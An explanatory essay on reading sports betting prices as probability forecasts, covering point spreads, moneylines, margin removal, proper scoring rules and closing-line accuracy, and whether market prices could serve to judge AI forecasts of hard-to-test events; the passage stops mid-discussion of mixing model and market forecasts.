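# Betting-market prices as forecasts, and what their accuracy implies for judging AI forecasts of events that are hard to test

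## Betting lines, probability forecasts and the problem of testing them

A betting line is the price at which a bookmaker accepts bets on an event, most often a sports match. The price depends on how likely each result is, so it is also a public forecast that anyone can check after the match. Bookmakers price thousands of matches every year, and few other public forecasts have been tested as often.

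That record now matters outside sport because people want AI systems to give probabilities for wars, pandemics and technical breakthroughs. Many of these questions will not be settled in time to show whether the probabilities were any good. One way round this, taken from betting, is to compare the forecast with a market price instead of with the outcome. To judge that idea, a reader needs to know what a betting price is and how to score a probability.

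### One game and its prices

On 8 February 2026 the Seattle Seahawks played the New England Patriots in Super Bowl LX, the final of the American football season. Seattle was the favourite, and bookmakers offered two main bets on the result.

The first was a bet against the point spread, the number of points the favourite must win by more than for a bet on it to pay. The spread was 4.5, which bookmakers write as −4.5 for Seattle and +4.5 for New England. A bet on Seattle paid if Seattle won by five points or more, and a bet on New England paid if the Patriots won or lost by four or fewer. The game page in Fox Sports' *Super Bowl LX* (2026) records that Seattle won 29–13, so bets on Seattle paid. The half point rules out ties. When the spread is a whole number and the favourite wins by exactly that many points, the bookmaker refunds bets on both teams.

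Bookmakers set the spread so that each side is roughly an even bet, and can then offer the same payout on both. The usual terms are a stake of $110 to win $100, which bettors write as −110. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, works out what those terms demand of a bettor. If a bet wins with probability *p*, the bettor breaks even when

100*p* − 110(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 110/210 = 0.5238.

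Anyone who stakes 11 to win 10 must win 52.38% of bets to break even. A bettor who wins exactly half loses an average of $5 on each $110 bet, or 4.5% of the stake. *Betting with a Point Spread* (Whelan, 2026) gives the same figure for the bookmaker's margin on such a bet. *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) found similar losses using prices for 36,609 American basketball and football games. Spread bets lost 4.1% on underdogs and 4.8% on favourites, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

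The other bet was the moneyline, which gives odds on which side wins outright, whatever the score. Fox Sports lists Seattle at −231 and New England at +191. A negative number is the stake needed to win $100; a positive number is the amount that a $100 stake would win. The break-even sum from above turns each into an implied probability:

- Seattle: 231/331 = 69.8%
- New England: 100/291 = 34.4%

These add up to 104.2%, although exactly one team had to win. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin, the charge built into the odds. (On a spread bet at −110, the two sides imply 52.38% each, or 104.8% together, which is the 4.5% loss measured differently.) Dividing each figure by the total removes the margin and gives fair probabilities of 67.0% for Seattle and 33.0% for New England. This assumes that the bookmaker charges both sides in proportion, which is only roughly true.

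Lines also move. Seattle opened as a 3.5-point favourite, and the spread rose to 4.5 as money came in on the Seahawks, according to NBC Sports' *Seahawks favored by 4.5 over Patriots in Super Bowl LX*. The spread touched five points along the way at another bookmaker, according to theScore's *Seahawks favored over Patriots in Super Bowl LX*. The closing line is the last spread or set of odds that a bookmaker quotes before the event starts. BetMGM reported that Seattle closed there at 4.5 points and −235 on the moneyline (Newsday, 2026). Most moves are small. Levitt found that in professional football, the spread on the Tuesday before a Sunday game was within one point of the spread at kickoff in 90% of cases.

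A bettor keeps the terms in force when the bet was made, so someone who took Seattle at −3.5 on the first day held a slightly better bet than someone who took −4.5 at the close. The early bet would also have paid out on a four-point win. The size of that advantage is known before the game starts, which is the basis for the idea that closing prices can be used to grade forecasters.

### Scoring a probability

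Seattle won, but one game can't show whether 67% was a good forecast, since a 67% chance leaves plenty of room for either result. An evaluator can instead compute a score from each forecast and its outcome, then average the scores over many forecasts. A bad scoring formula gives forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) was written at the US Weather Bureau with this problem in mind. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them were tempted to forecast whatever would earn the best grade.

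Glenn Brier's remedy is now the most common score for probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 67% for Seattle scores (1 − 0.67)² = 0.109. Had Seattle lost, it would have scored 0.67² = 0.449. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (The 1950 version adds up the errors on both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones.)

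The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. The same forecast scores ln 0.67 = −0.40 after a Seattle win and ln 0.33 = −1.11 after a loss. The log score penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives the eventual loser a 99% chance, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is −4.6. Pushing the forecast to 99.9% raises the Brier score only to 0.998 but lowers the log score to −6.9. A forecaster who was certain of the wrong result gets a log score of minus infinity.

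Under both formulas the best policy is to report one's honest belief. Take a forecaster who thinks Seattle has a 70% chance and is wondering what number *q* to announce. The Brier score this forecaster should expect is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 stays the same whatever probability *q* the forecaster announces, and the other term reaches its minimum, zero, when *q* is 0.7. The expected log score is 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). Its slope, 0.7/*q* − 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the expected score is highest.

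| Announced chance (true belief 70%) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.300 | minus infinity |

Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, our forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so exaggerating would give a better expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score "strictly proper" if the honest report is the single best one, and they trace the idea back at least to 1952.

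### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score reflects both how hard the questions were and how well the forecaster did on them, and simple arithmetic can separate the two. Suppose a forecaster gives the home team an 80% chance of winning each of ten games and a 40% chance of winning each of ten others. The home team wins seven of the first ten and three of the second, for a total of ten wins in 20 games.

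- **Outcome uncertainty** depends only on how often the event happens. With a base rate of 50% it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the score for announcing the base rate every time.
- **Calibration error** is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The forecaster said 80% and saw 70%, then said 40% and saw 30%. Both gaps are 0.1, so the error is 0.01.
- **Discrimination** is how far the observed frequencies in the groups spread out from the base rate. They are 70% and 30% against 50%, so the mean squared spread is 0.04. The technical literature calls this "resolution".

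The Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus discrimination, which here is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22. Scoring the 20 games one at a time gives the same number.

Good calibration is easy to achieve without making informative forecasts. A forecaster who said 50% for all 20 games would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.25, but would have given no useful information. Brier made much the same point about rain forecasts, arguing that agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%.

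The same split helps in judging AI forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested several language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to search or news. On questions that settled after the training cutoff the paper set, Anthropic's Claude Opus models scored 0.193, which is 0.215 for uncertainty plus 0.012 for calibration error minus 0.034 for discrimination. Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score by only 0.012. The models mostly lacked the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is unsurprising without access to news and is little evidence of what AI forecasters can do with search.

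The uncertainty term also explains why raw scores can't be compared directly across different sets of questions. A score of 0.20 would be remarkable on bets against the spread, where each side wins about half the time. The same score would be poor on events that happen one time in ten, since forecasting 10% every time scores 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

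### From sports prices to forecasts that nobody can check yet

All of these methods require known outcomes, and sport provides many. The sample in Moskowitz and Vasudevan covers about eight years of games, each with a price before the start and a final score a few hours later.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, covers 38 near-term questions that had settled by mid-2025. The tournament's main purpose was to forecast the long-term risks, and a good record on the near-term questions is at best indirect evidence that those forecasts are accurate. The long-term risks are hard to test because they are rare, have few comparable cases, or will be settled too late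 for anyone to score the forecasts in time.

Even when such a question is settled, one outcome may be weak evidence of how good the forecast was. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that in summer 2026 leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics. He lists this among the forecasting failures. It may well have been one, but events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and we can't tell a bad forecast from bad luck by a single surprise. The essay's better evidence is that forecasters underestimated AI progress year after year.

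AI systems now forecast ordinary short-term questions about as well as top humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a proven record at the top of forecasting tournaments, though the human forecasts were last collected in 2024. In the newest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin well within chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). An AI had already won the site's seasonal cup (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Alexander asks how far this skill declines on less ordinary questions, which is difficult to measure for hard-to-test events because forecasts can't be scored against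 outcomes in the usual way.

Hence the appeal of a substitute for outcomes. The argument for using prices goes in three steps:

1. Closing prices in sports betting are accurate, as thousands of settled games show.
2. A forecast's distance from the closing price can therefore stand in for the outcome when judging the forecaster.
3. The same can be done for AI forecasts of hard-to-test events, with a later market or crowd price in place of the closing line.

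The second step is based on the formula for the expected Brier score, (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance and *q* the forecast. In the honest-reporting example, this came to (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21. The last term is the same for every forecaster. If the fair closing probability equals the true chance, squared distance from that probability therefore ranks forecasters as their Brier scores would over a very long run. The ranking is available at kickoff and doesn't depend on luck in the game. Against a closing probability of 67%, a forecast of 72% has a squared distance of 0.0025 and a forecast of 60% has 0.0049, so the first forecaster ranks higher.

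But if Seattle's true chance was 60%, the second forecaster was exactly right, and this price-based score still puts them behind. In football, an analyst who suspects errors of this kind can check thousands of past games to see whether teams priced at 67% won about 67% of the time. No comparable set of past cases exists for a pandemic question that settles in 2050, so anyone who takes the third step needs some other reason to trust the price.

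## How a betting line is made and how it is read as a probability

The process that produces a price could be one reason to trust it before the outcome is known. In American football, a bookmaker usually posts an opening line about a week before the game and uses incoming bets to update it until kickoff. How well the final line forecasts the result depends on whose knowledge it reflects and what the bookmaker is trying to achieve.

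### From the opening line to the close

Bookmakers start from statistical models, which they know can be wrong. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) explains that they protect themselves by accepting only small bets at first, drawing on *Interception*, a 2023 book about modern bookmaking by Ed Miller and Matthew Davidow. The low limits cap the losses from a bad opening line, and bookmakers can see from the bets where the line may be off. If bettors with a good record all take the favourite at −3, the bookmaker can move the line to −3.5 before letting anyone stake a large sum.

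Bookmakers also keep track of who is betting. Most online bookmakers restrict the stakes of customers who win consistently, or ban them. So-called sharp bookmakers, such as Pinnacle, let winners keep betting. Winners' bets are more likely to move the odds than ordinary customers' bets, so the line reflects some bettors' opinions more than others', even in its first days.

Levitt notes that bookmakers all offer nearly identical spreads on a given game. Even the illegal bookmakers studied in Koleman Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* kept their prices close to those of the legal market. This is to be expected, because a bookmaker with an unusual line attracts bets from everyone who trusts the other bookmakers more, and copying a line is easy. Ten bookmakers quoting 4.5 points therefore don't amount to ten independent forecasts, since most of the quotes may be copies of one or two.

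After the line opens, changes to it are few and small. Levitt counted an average of 1.4 changes per game in the five days before kickoff, and 85% of them were by half a point, the smallest step available. Each change should reflect information the earlier line missed, such as an injury, but only results can show whether it did.

### Do bookmakers balance the bets?

According to the popular account of bookmaking, bookmakers set the line to split the money evenly between the two teams. Suppose bettors stake $110 on each team at −110. Whichever team wins, the bookmaker collects $110 from the losers, pays $100 to the winners and keeps $10. A bookmaker who works this way doesn't need to predict the game. Such a line is a forecast of how people will bet, and it is a good forecast of the game only if bettors are right on average.

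In the rival account, bookmakers set the line they want and accept uneven betting. They lose money on some games but come out ahead over a season, provided they judge games at least as well as their customers do. Levitt's *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004), the published version of the 2002 working paper, argues for this account.

The argument starts from the bookmaker's expected profit. Let *p* be the chance that the favourite covers the spread, meaning that it wins by enough for bets on it to pay, and let *f* be the share of the money bet on the favourite. For each bet of $110 to win $100, the bookmaker expects to keep

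210(*f* + *p* − 2*fp*) − 100 dollars.

This comes to $5 if either *p* is one half (the spread is accurate) or *f* is one half (the bets are balanced), whatever the other value is. A bookmaker therefore needs only one of the two.

The bookmaker can also earn more than $5 if bettors like favourites too much. It can set the spread slightly too high, so that favourites cover less than half the time but still attract most of the money. With 63% of the money on favourites and a 48% chance that the favourite covers, the expected profit is $6.09.

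To see which account fits, Levitt used the entries in a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 season. The 285 contestants each paid $250 to enter and were supposed to pick five games a week against the spread. They made 19,770 picks on 242 games. If each pick had been a coin toss, the more popular team would have received between 50% and 55% of the picks in nearly two-thirds of the games. That happened in only a fifth of them. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were for one team.

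The imbalance was also easy to predict. Favourites drew 60.6% of the picks overall and 68.2% when they were the visiting team. A bookmaker who wanted balance could have raised those spreads.

Game results fit the idea that bookmakers take advantage of this preference. Over 21 seasons, favourites covered in 48.2% of 4,793 games, and visiting favourites in only 46.7%. Someone who always bet against visiting favourites would have won 53.3% of the time, just above the 52.38% needed to break even. Levitt concludes that bookmakers had distorted the spreads about as far as they could without giving bettors an easy profit. By this estimate, the distortion raised bookmakers' expected profit by 23%, to $6.16 per bet. It added little risk, because gains and losses on separate games largely cancel out. A bookmaker in the 63% and 48% position would lose money in fewer than one in a hundred seasons of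 about 250 games.

The 23% is calculated by assuming that bettors win 49.45% of their bets. The contest results don't support it, because contestants won 50.1% of their picks. Levitt treats the difference as weak evidence that popular picks contain some information. All picks also counted equally, so the contest measured the number of people on each side rather than the amount of money.

Later studies fill that gap with real betting records. *NFL bettor biases and price setting* used one source for the dollars bet and another for the number of bets, and found in both that bettors preferred big favourites and visiting favourites. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach used records from four sportsbooks and found the same preference for favourites in basketball. The favourite's share of the bets grew with the size of the spread.

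Whelan also thinks the evidence is against the balancing account, and quotes the Las Vegas bookmaker Jay Kornegay, who called the idea that bookmakers want to balance every game an "urban legend". The illegal bookmakers in Strumpf's study all carried substantial financial risk, although they had cheap ways to get rid of it. On this evidence, a football spread is mainly the bookmaker's forecast, distorted slightly to profit from bettors' habits.

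### Why a crowd can be right, and when it goes wrong

Bookmakers still learn from bettors, and simple arithmetic shows why many people together may know more than one. Suppose three people estimate that the favourite will win by 1, 4 and 10 points, and it wins by 7.

- The individual errors are 6, 3 and 3 points. Their squares are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18.
- The crowd's estimate is the mean of the three, 5 points. It misses by 2, for a squared error of 4.
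- The estimates lie 4, 1 and 5 points from that mean. The squares of these distances are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14.

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of opinion: 4 = 18 − 14. This holds for any set of numbers. If *x* is one person's estimate, *c* the crowd's mean and *t* the truth, then

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*).

Squaring both sides and averaging over people gives the two squared terms plus a cross term, which is zero because differences from a mean average to zero.

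The crowd's squared error can therefore never be larger than the average squared error of its members, but it can be almost as large. If the three people had said 1, 2 and 3, their mean would have missed by 5 points, for a squared error of 25. The average individual squared error would have been 25.67. Averaging would have helped little because all three guesses were too low, and it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

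Football bettors share an error of this kind. In an experiment that ran for a whole NFL season, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had fans wager more than $20,000 on games against the spread. The researchers set the spreads to put favourites at a disadvantage, so a wise crowd should have preferred underdogs. The crowd picked favourites more often, even when the bettors knew the spreads were unfair to favourites. Experience did not help, and the bias grew during the season. The researchers suggest that people explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

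In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Joseph Simmons, one of the researchers, gives a plausible reason for the bias, which is that people first think about who will win and usually settle on the favourite. They then rarely change their minds when they consider the spread. Walker, Turpin and colleagues found supporting evidence in basketball in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*. The faster people named the team they expected to win, the more likely they were to back the favourite against the spread.

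The same crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate when Simmons and colleagues asked for the difference in points instead of a pick against the spread. Asking for the difference is appealing partly because a pick leaves out how far from the spread someone expects the result to be. Suppose the spread is 6.5 and three people expect the favourite to win by 7, win by 7 and lose by 5. Two of the three would pick the favourite, but their average estimate is a win by 3, which favours the underdog. The error of an average estimate is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates, but a majority vote has no such guarantee.

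The experiment is good evidence against polling fans on point spreads, but weaker evidence against betting prices. A poll counts everyone equally, while in a market a confident, well-funded person can bet more than a hundred casual fans combined, and a bookmaker can give extra weight to customers who have won before. Weighting by money isn't enough to remove the bias, since bettors in the later NFL records also put more money on favourites. The line stays close to the truth because the bookmaker only partly adjusts it in response to the bets, and because a larger error would attract bettors who could exploit it.

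Levitt found no sign of such people among the contestants, whose earlier success did not predict their later success. But even a full season's entry was only 85 picks, and with that many picks, luck alone gives win rates a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. A bettor who wins 54% of the time in the long run, which is enough for a profit, would be hard to identify.

### From a point spread to a chance of winning

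Judging a spread as a forecast of who wins requires converting its points into a probability. If the spread is fair, the favourite has a 50% chance of covering it, so the spread estimates the median margin. This need not be the most likely margin or the mean. If some of the favourite's possible 20-point wins became 40-point wins, the mean would rise but the median would not change.

Converting the median into a chance of winning also requires knowing how widely results scatter around it. In *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, Stern (1991) subtracted the spread from the favourite's actual margin in each game of the 1981, 1983 and 1984 NFL seasons. The differences were close to a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation slightly below 14 points. *Converting College Football Point Spread Differentials to Probability* (Sides, Harvill and Sides,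 2022) gives Stern's standard deviation as 13.86 and more recent values as 13.5.

The favourite wins the game unless it falls short of the spread by more than the spread itself. Under Stern's model its chance of winning is therefore

Φ(spread / 13.86),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. For a 3-point favourite, 3/13.86 is 0.216 and the chance is 58.6%. For a 7-point favourite, 7/13.86 is 0.505 and the chance is 69.3%. Using 13.5 instead changes these to 58.8% and 69.8%, so the exact standard deviation matters little.

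The bookmakers' distortion is small for a single game. On the same curve, if favourites cover 48.2% of the time instead of 50%, spreads are too high by about 0.6 points on average. Correcting this would lower a 3-point favourite's estimated chance of winning from 58.6% to about 56.8%.

A bigger weakness of the model is that winning margins in football don't follow a smooth curve. A field goal is worth three points and a touchdown with the usual extra point is worth seven, so many games end with margins of three or seven. In the college games from 1980 to 2014 that Sides and colleagues used, 9.6% ended with a three-point margin, 7.3% with seven and only 2.6% with five. The normal curve they fitted to those games gives each of these margins about 3.5%. NFL games show the same pattern. In a comment under *Today’s Big Match-Up* (2019), the sociologist Jay Livingston noted that 16% of that season's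 games ended with a three-point margin.

Bookmakers are therefore reluctant to move a spread to or past three. Livingston's example is the 2019 Super Bowl, where the betting was so lopsided that bookmakers stood to lose a lot of money if the more heavily backed side won. They still kept the line at 2.5. If they had moved it to 3 and the favourite had won by three, they would have had to pay everyone who took the favourite at −2.5 and refund everyone who took the underdog at +3.

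Sides and colleagues correct for the clustering by reweighting the normal curve. They multiply the probability of each margin by a factor, such as 2.7 for three points and 0.7 for five, then rescale so that the total is 1. In their example, a college game between Baylor and Texas in October 2021, Baylor closed as a 2.5-point favourite and a public rating system rated it 2.9 points better than Texas. The plain normal curve gives Baylor a 51.1% chance of covering, just below the break-even rate, and the corrected curve gives it 53.2%, just above that rate.

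Clustering may also help explain why the spread and the moneyline for Super Bowl LX implied different probabilities. Seattle was favored by 4.5 points, which gives it a 62.7% chance of winning under Stern's model, but the moneyline gave 67.0% after the bookmaker's margin was removed. If the spread was fair, Seattle had a 50% chance of winning by five or more points. The chance of winning by one to four points is then 17.0% based on the moneyline, but only 12.7% under the model's normal curve. Three points, the most common winning margin in football, is in that range, so the curve probably understates the chance of a narrow win. The moneyline, with the bookmaker's margin removed, is the more direct source for a team's chance of winning.

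### Removing the bookmaker's margin

A favourite at −150 and an underdog at +130 have implied probabilities of 150/250 = 0.600 and 100/230 = 0.435, which add up to 1.035. Proportional scaling, the method used for the Super Bowl odds, divides both by the total and gives 0.580 and 0.420. The favourite's 58.0% is close to the 58.6% that Stern's model gives a 3-point favourite.

Proportional scaling is exactly right if the bookmaker has applied the same margin to every outcome, as Whelan notes in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*. Usually the margin is larger on unlikely winners, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias, so scaling everything by the same factor leaves longshots with too high a probability. Two common alternatives reduce longshots' probabilities by more than proportional scaling does.

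**Shin's method** comes from a model that the economist Hyun Song Shin developed in the early 1990s. It assumes that a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders who already know the result. Insiders do the most damage when they back a longshot that wins, because the payout is large, so the bookmaker shortens the odds on longshots more. If *r* is the implied probability of an outcome and *s* is the sum of all the implied probabilities, the fair probability is

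[√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*r*²/*s*) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)].

A computer tries values of *z* until the probabilities add up to 1. With only two outcomes, this gives the same result as subtracting half the excess from each outcome's probability, according to the R Project's documentation for a package that converts odds. In the example, the favourite's probability is 0.600 − 0.017 = 0.583 and the underdog's is 0.417.

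**The power method** raises every implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. For these odds the power is about 1.053, which gives probabilities of 0.584 and 0.416.

The choice of method changes the estimated probability for the −150 favourite by less than half a percentage point, but it matters much more for longshots. The table adds Seattle's Super Bowl odds, an underdog at +1100 whose opponent is at −2000, and the outsider in a six-runner race from the R Project's documentation. The implied probabilities in that race are 87%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, which add up to 125%.

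| Bet | Implied probability | Proportional | Shin | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite at −150 | 60.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| Seattle at −231 | 69.8% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Underdog at +1100 | 8.3% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Outsider in a six-runner race | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For the +1100 underdog, proportional scaling gives nearly 1.5 times the probability that the power method does. For the outsider in the race, it gives about eight times the probability that Shin's method does. If the outsider won, the same odds would therefore produce a log score of −4.8 with proportional scaling and −6.9 with Shin's method. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from all six runners would give the outsider a probability of −3.2%, so that shortcut is safe only with two outcomes and moderate odds.

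None of the three methods has a secure theoretical basis. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, checked the methods' assumptions against 90,014 soccer matches priced by five bookmakers. Proportional scaling assumes that bettors lose equally on all outcomes, which the favourite-longshot bias contradicts. The power method assumes a relation between odds and probabilities that needed an extra constant to fit the data. Shin's model, as they read it, implies that odds should be less accurate where margins are lower, because fewer insiders bet there. They found no significant relation between margin and accuracy.

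In a 2024 paper, Whelan makes a more basic objection to Shin's model, that its estimated share of insiders really measures the bookmaker's margin. Across 84,230 European soccer matches, the correlation between the two was 0.99. For an evenly matched contest with implied probabilities totaling 105%, the standard calculation gives 5% insiders even if there are none. This error arises because the model assumes that bookmakers make no profit. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2023.

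Whelan shows that longshots can be overpriced in a market with no insiders, simply because bettors disagree about the chances. This is a strong argument against using Shin's method to detect insiders. It is a weaker argument against using the method to remove the margin, because the formula still takes more from longshots, which is the right direction.

Goto and colleagues propose lowering each implied probability by the same number of standard errors, and they found that this beat the older formulas for most of the five bookmakers. In another version, they fit a single number to past results to estimate the size of the favourite-longshot bias. The choice of formula matters little for an ordinary favourite, because proportional scaling is good enough. But whether a 1% outsider's fair chance is 0.8% or 0.1% can't be determined from the odds alone, and the only way to find out is to look at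 how often similar outsiders have won.

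## How accurate closing lines are

Researchers have compared betting lines with results for decades, and most studies test one of two claims. The first is that lines are unbiased, meaning that on average teams do no better or worse than the line predicts. The second is that no betting rule makes money after the bookmaker's margin.

A line can be biased without being profitable to bet against. In Levitt's data, favourites covered 48.2% of the time, so the spreads were biased. But someone who always backed the underdog would have won 51.8% of bets and still lost money, because breaking even takes 52.38%. A line can also be unbiased and beatable. Suppose spreads are three points too high in half of all games and three points too low in the other half. The errors average zero, but a bettor who could tell which games were which would win 58.6% of bets under Stern's model.

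### Two tests

The usual test for bias is a regression, which fits a straight line through past results:

home team's winning margin = *a* + *b* × spread + error.

The spread here is the number of points by which the line favors the home team, negative if the home team is the underdog. If spreads are unbiased, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. An *a* of 1 would mean that home teams beat the spread by a point on average. With a *b* of 1.1, a 10-point favorite would win by 11 on average.

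Football scores vary so much that this test needs many games. The standard deviation of the error is about 14 points, so the average error over a 256-game season has a standard error of 0.87 points. Detecting the 0.6-point bias implied by Levitt's figures takes more than 2,100 games, or about eight seasons.

The test of the second claim counts winning bets. If a rule wins a share *w* of *n* bets against the spread, the test statistic is

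*z* = (*w* − 11/21) / √[(11/21)(10/21)/*n*],

where 11/21 is the break-even rate. Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, applied this formula to 628 tests of betting rules from 46 papers. By the usual standard, a rule counts as profitable if *z* is above 1.64, which a rule that only breaks even would reach by luck one time in twenty. A rule that wins 55% of its bets needs about 980 bets to pass.

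### Small biases in point spreads

NFL spreads are nearly unbiased. The average error in Stern's data was 0.07 points, and *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) reports a similar figure for 2002 to 2011. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) recounts that results like these led Harville in 1980 and Stern in 1991 to argue that spreads should be the standard for judging any other pre-game prediction.

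An average near zero can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers also look at particular kinds of team. Underdogs do slightly better than the spread predicts. They covered more than half the time in 20 of the 22 tests that Vandenbruaene and colleagues collected, but only one of those tests showed a significant profit. Betting on home underdogs in the NFL was significantly profitable between 1973 and 1987, but in more recent samples they covered less than half the time. The cause of the earlier bias is disputed. In *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL*, Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach reject the idea that bettors underestimate how many points home underdogs will score, and point instead to a preference for betting on the best teams.

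One weakness of the regression test is that a 40-point rout pulls the fitted line a long way, even though to a bettor it is just one winning bet. Gray and Gray (1997), in *Testing Market Efficiency*, therefore used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result, here whether a team covers the spread. This let them bet only on games where the estimated probability was high. Their rules made significant profits on the games used to build the model. On games kept out of the model, several rules stayed profitable, while others gave inconsistent results. Gray and Gray also found that the advantage of home underdogs faded over the seasons.

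So the first claim is slightly false for point spreads, and the second has held up much better.

### Do teams win as often as the odds imply?

Moneylines allow a more direct check, because they give a probability for each game. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, collected the last available moneylines for 26,710 baseball games, 13,245 basketball games, 12,990 hockey games and 2,542 football games in four North American leagues between 2006 and 2016. They removed the bookmaker's margin by proportional scaling and divided each league's games into ten equal groups by the probability of a home win. In all four leagues, the differences between the expected and actual number of home wins in each group were small enough to be luck.

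This is good evidence of calibration, but the test can miss small errors. Each football group had only about 254 games, so its win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. In the paper's summary figures, home teams in the NBA, the professional basketball league, won 59.5% of games, but the odds implied 61.5% on average. Over 13,000 games, that gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 61.5% may include the bookmaker's margin, which averaged 1.93%. Removing the margin would lower the figure to about 60.3%, closer to the actual win rate.

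Newer basketball data show similar results. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied 1,421 NBA games on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given team wins. They regressed the results (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) on the last price before the game. The slope was 0.985 and the intercept 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from the ideal values of 1 and 0. The Brier score improved slightly over the final 24 hours, from 0.204 to 0.199.

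### Can anyone forecast better than the market?

Comparing the market with other ways of picking winners is a harder test than checking its calibration. Boulier and Stekler (2003), in *Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games*, compared four methods over the 1994–2000 seasons. The team favored by the betting market won 65.8% of the time, the home team 61.1%, and the team ranked higher by the *New York Times* 60.8%. The newspaper's sports editor picked the winner 59.7% of the time. The market came first in every season, although in 1996 it beat the next-best method by only a tenth of a percentage point.

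The editor could see the rankings and knew about injuries, but the editor's picks added no detectable information beyond the rankings and home advantage. Other experts did better. Chris Collinsworth, a former player, picked 66% to 69% of winners in three of those seasons, about the same as the market. But Collinsworth was the best of the four former players and coaches in the comparison, and another picked only 57% to 61%. The expert records also covered whole seasons, while the market figures left out the first few weeks.

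A more basic problem with counting correct picks is that it treats a 51% favourite and a 95% favourite alike. The Brier scores that Boulier and Stekler report for the market have the same problem, because they are calculated as if each pick were a forecast of 100%. Each score is therefore just the share of wrong picks, and can't be compared with the Brier score for the NBA prices.

Modern public models give probabilities. They include the sports network ESPN's Football Power Index and two models from the website FiveThirtyEight based on Elo ratings. All three rate every team and convert the difference in ratings into a chance of winning. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* found that, overall, all three picked winners less often than the betting odds did. It also simulated a $100 bet each time a model gave a team a higher chance than the odds implied. ESPN's model lost 2.5% of the money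 staked, FiveThirtyEight's original model lost 3.7%, and its version that adjusts for the quarterback lost 6.7%. Always betting on the home team lost 5.5%. Moneyline returns vary so much that these differences could easily be luck. For example, ESPN's model gained 17.7% in 2014 and lost 24.5% in 2020.

A model that loses to the market might still contain some information that the price lacks. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested this by mixing the two forecasts. In the mixture, the probability of each result is proportional to

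(market probability)^(1 − *w*) × (model probability)^*w*,

where *w* is the weight on the model. Suppose there are two possible results, and the market gives a team 60% while the model gives it 50%. With a weight of 0.3 on the model, the mixture comes to 57%. If the model adds nothing useful to the price, the best weight is zero.

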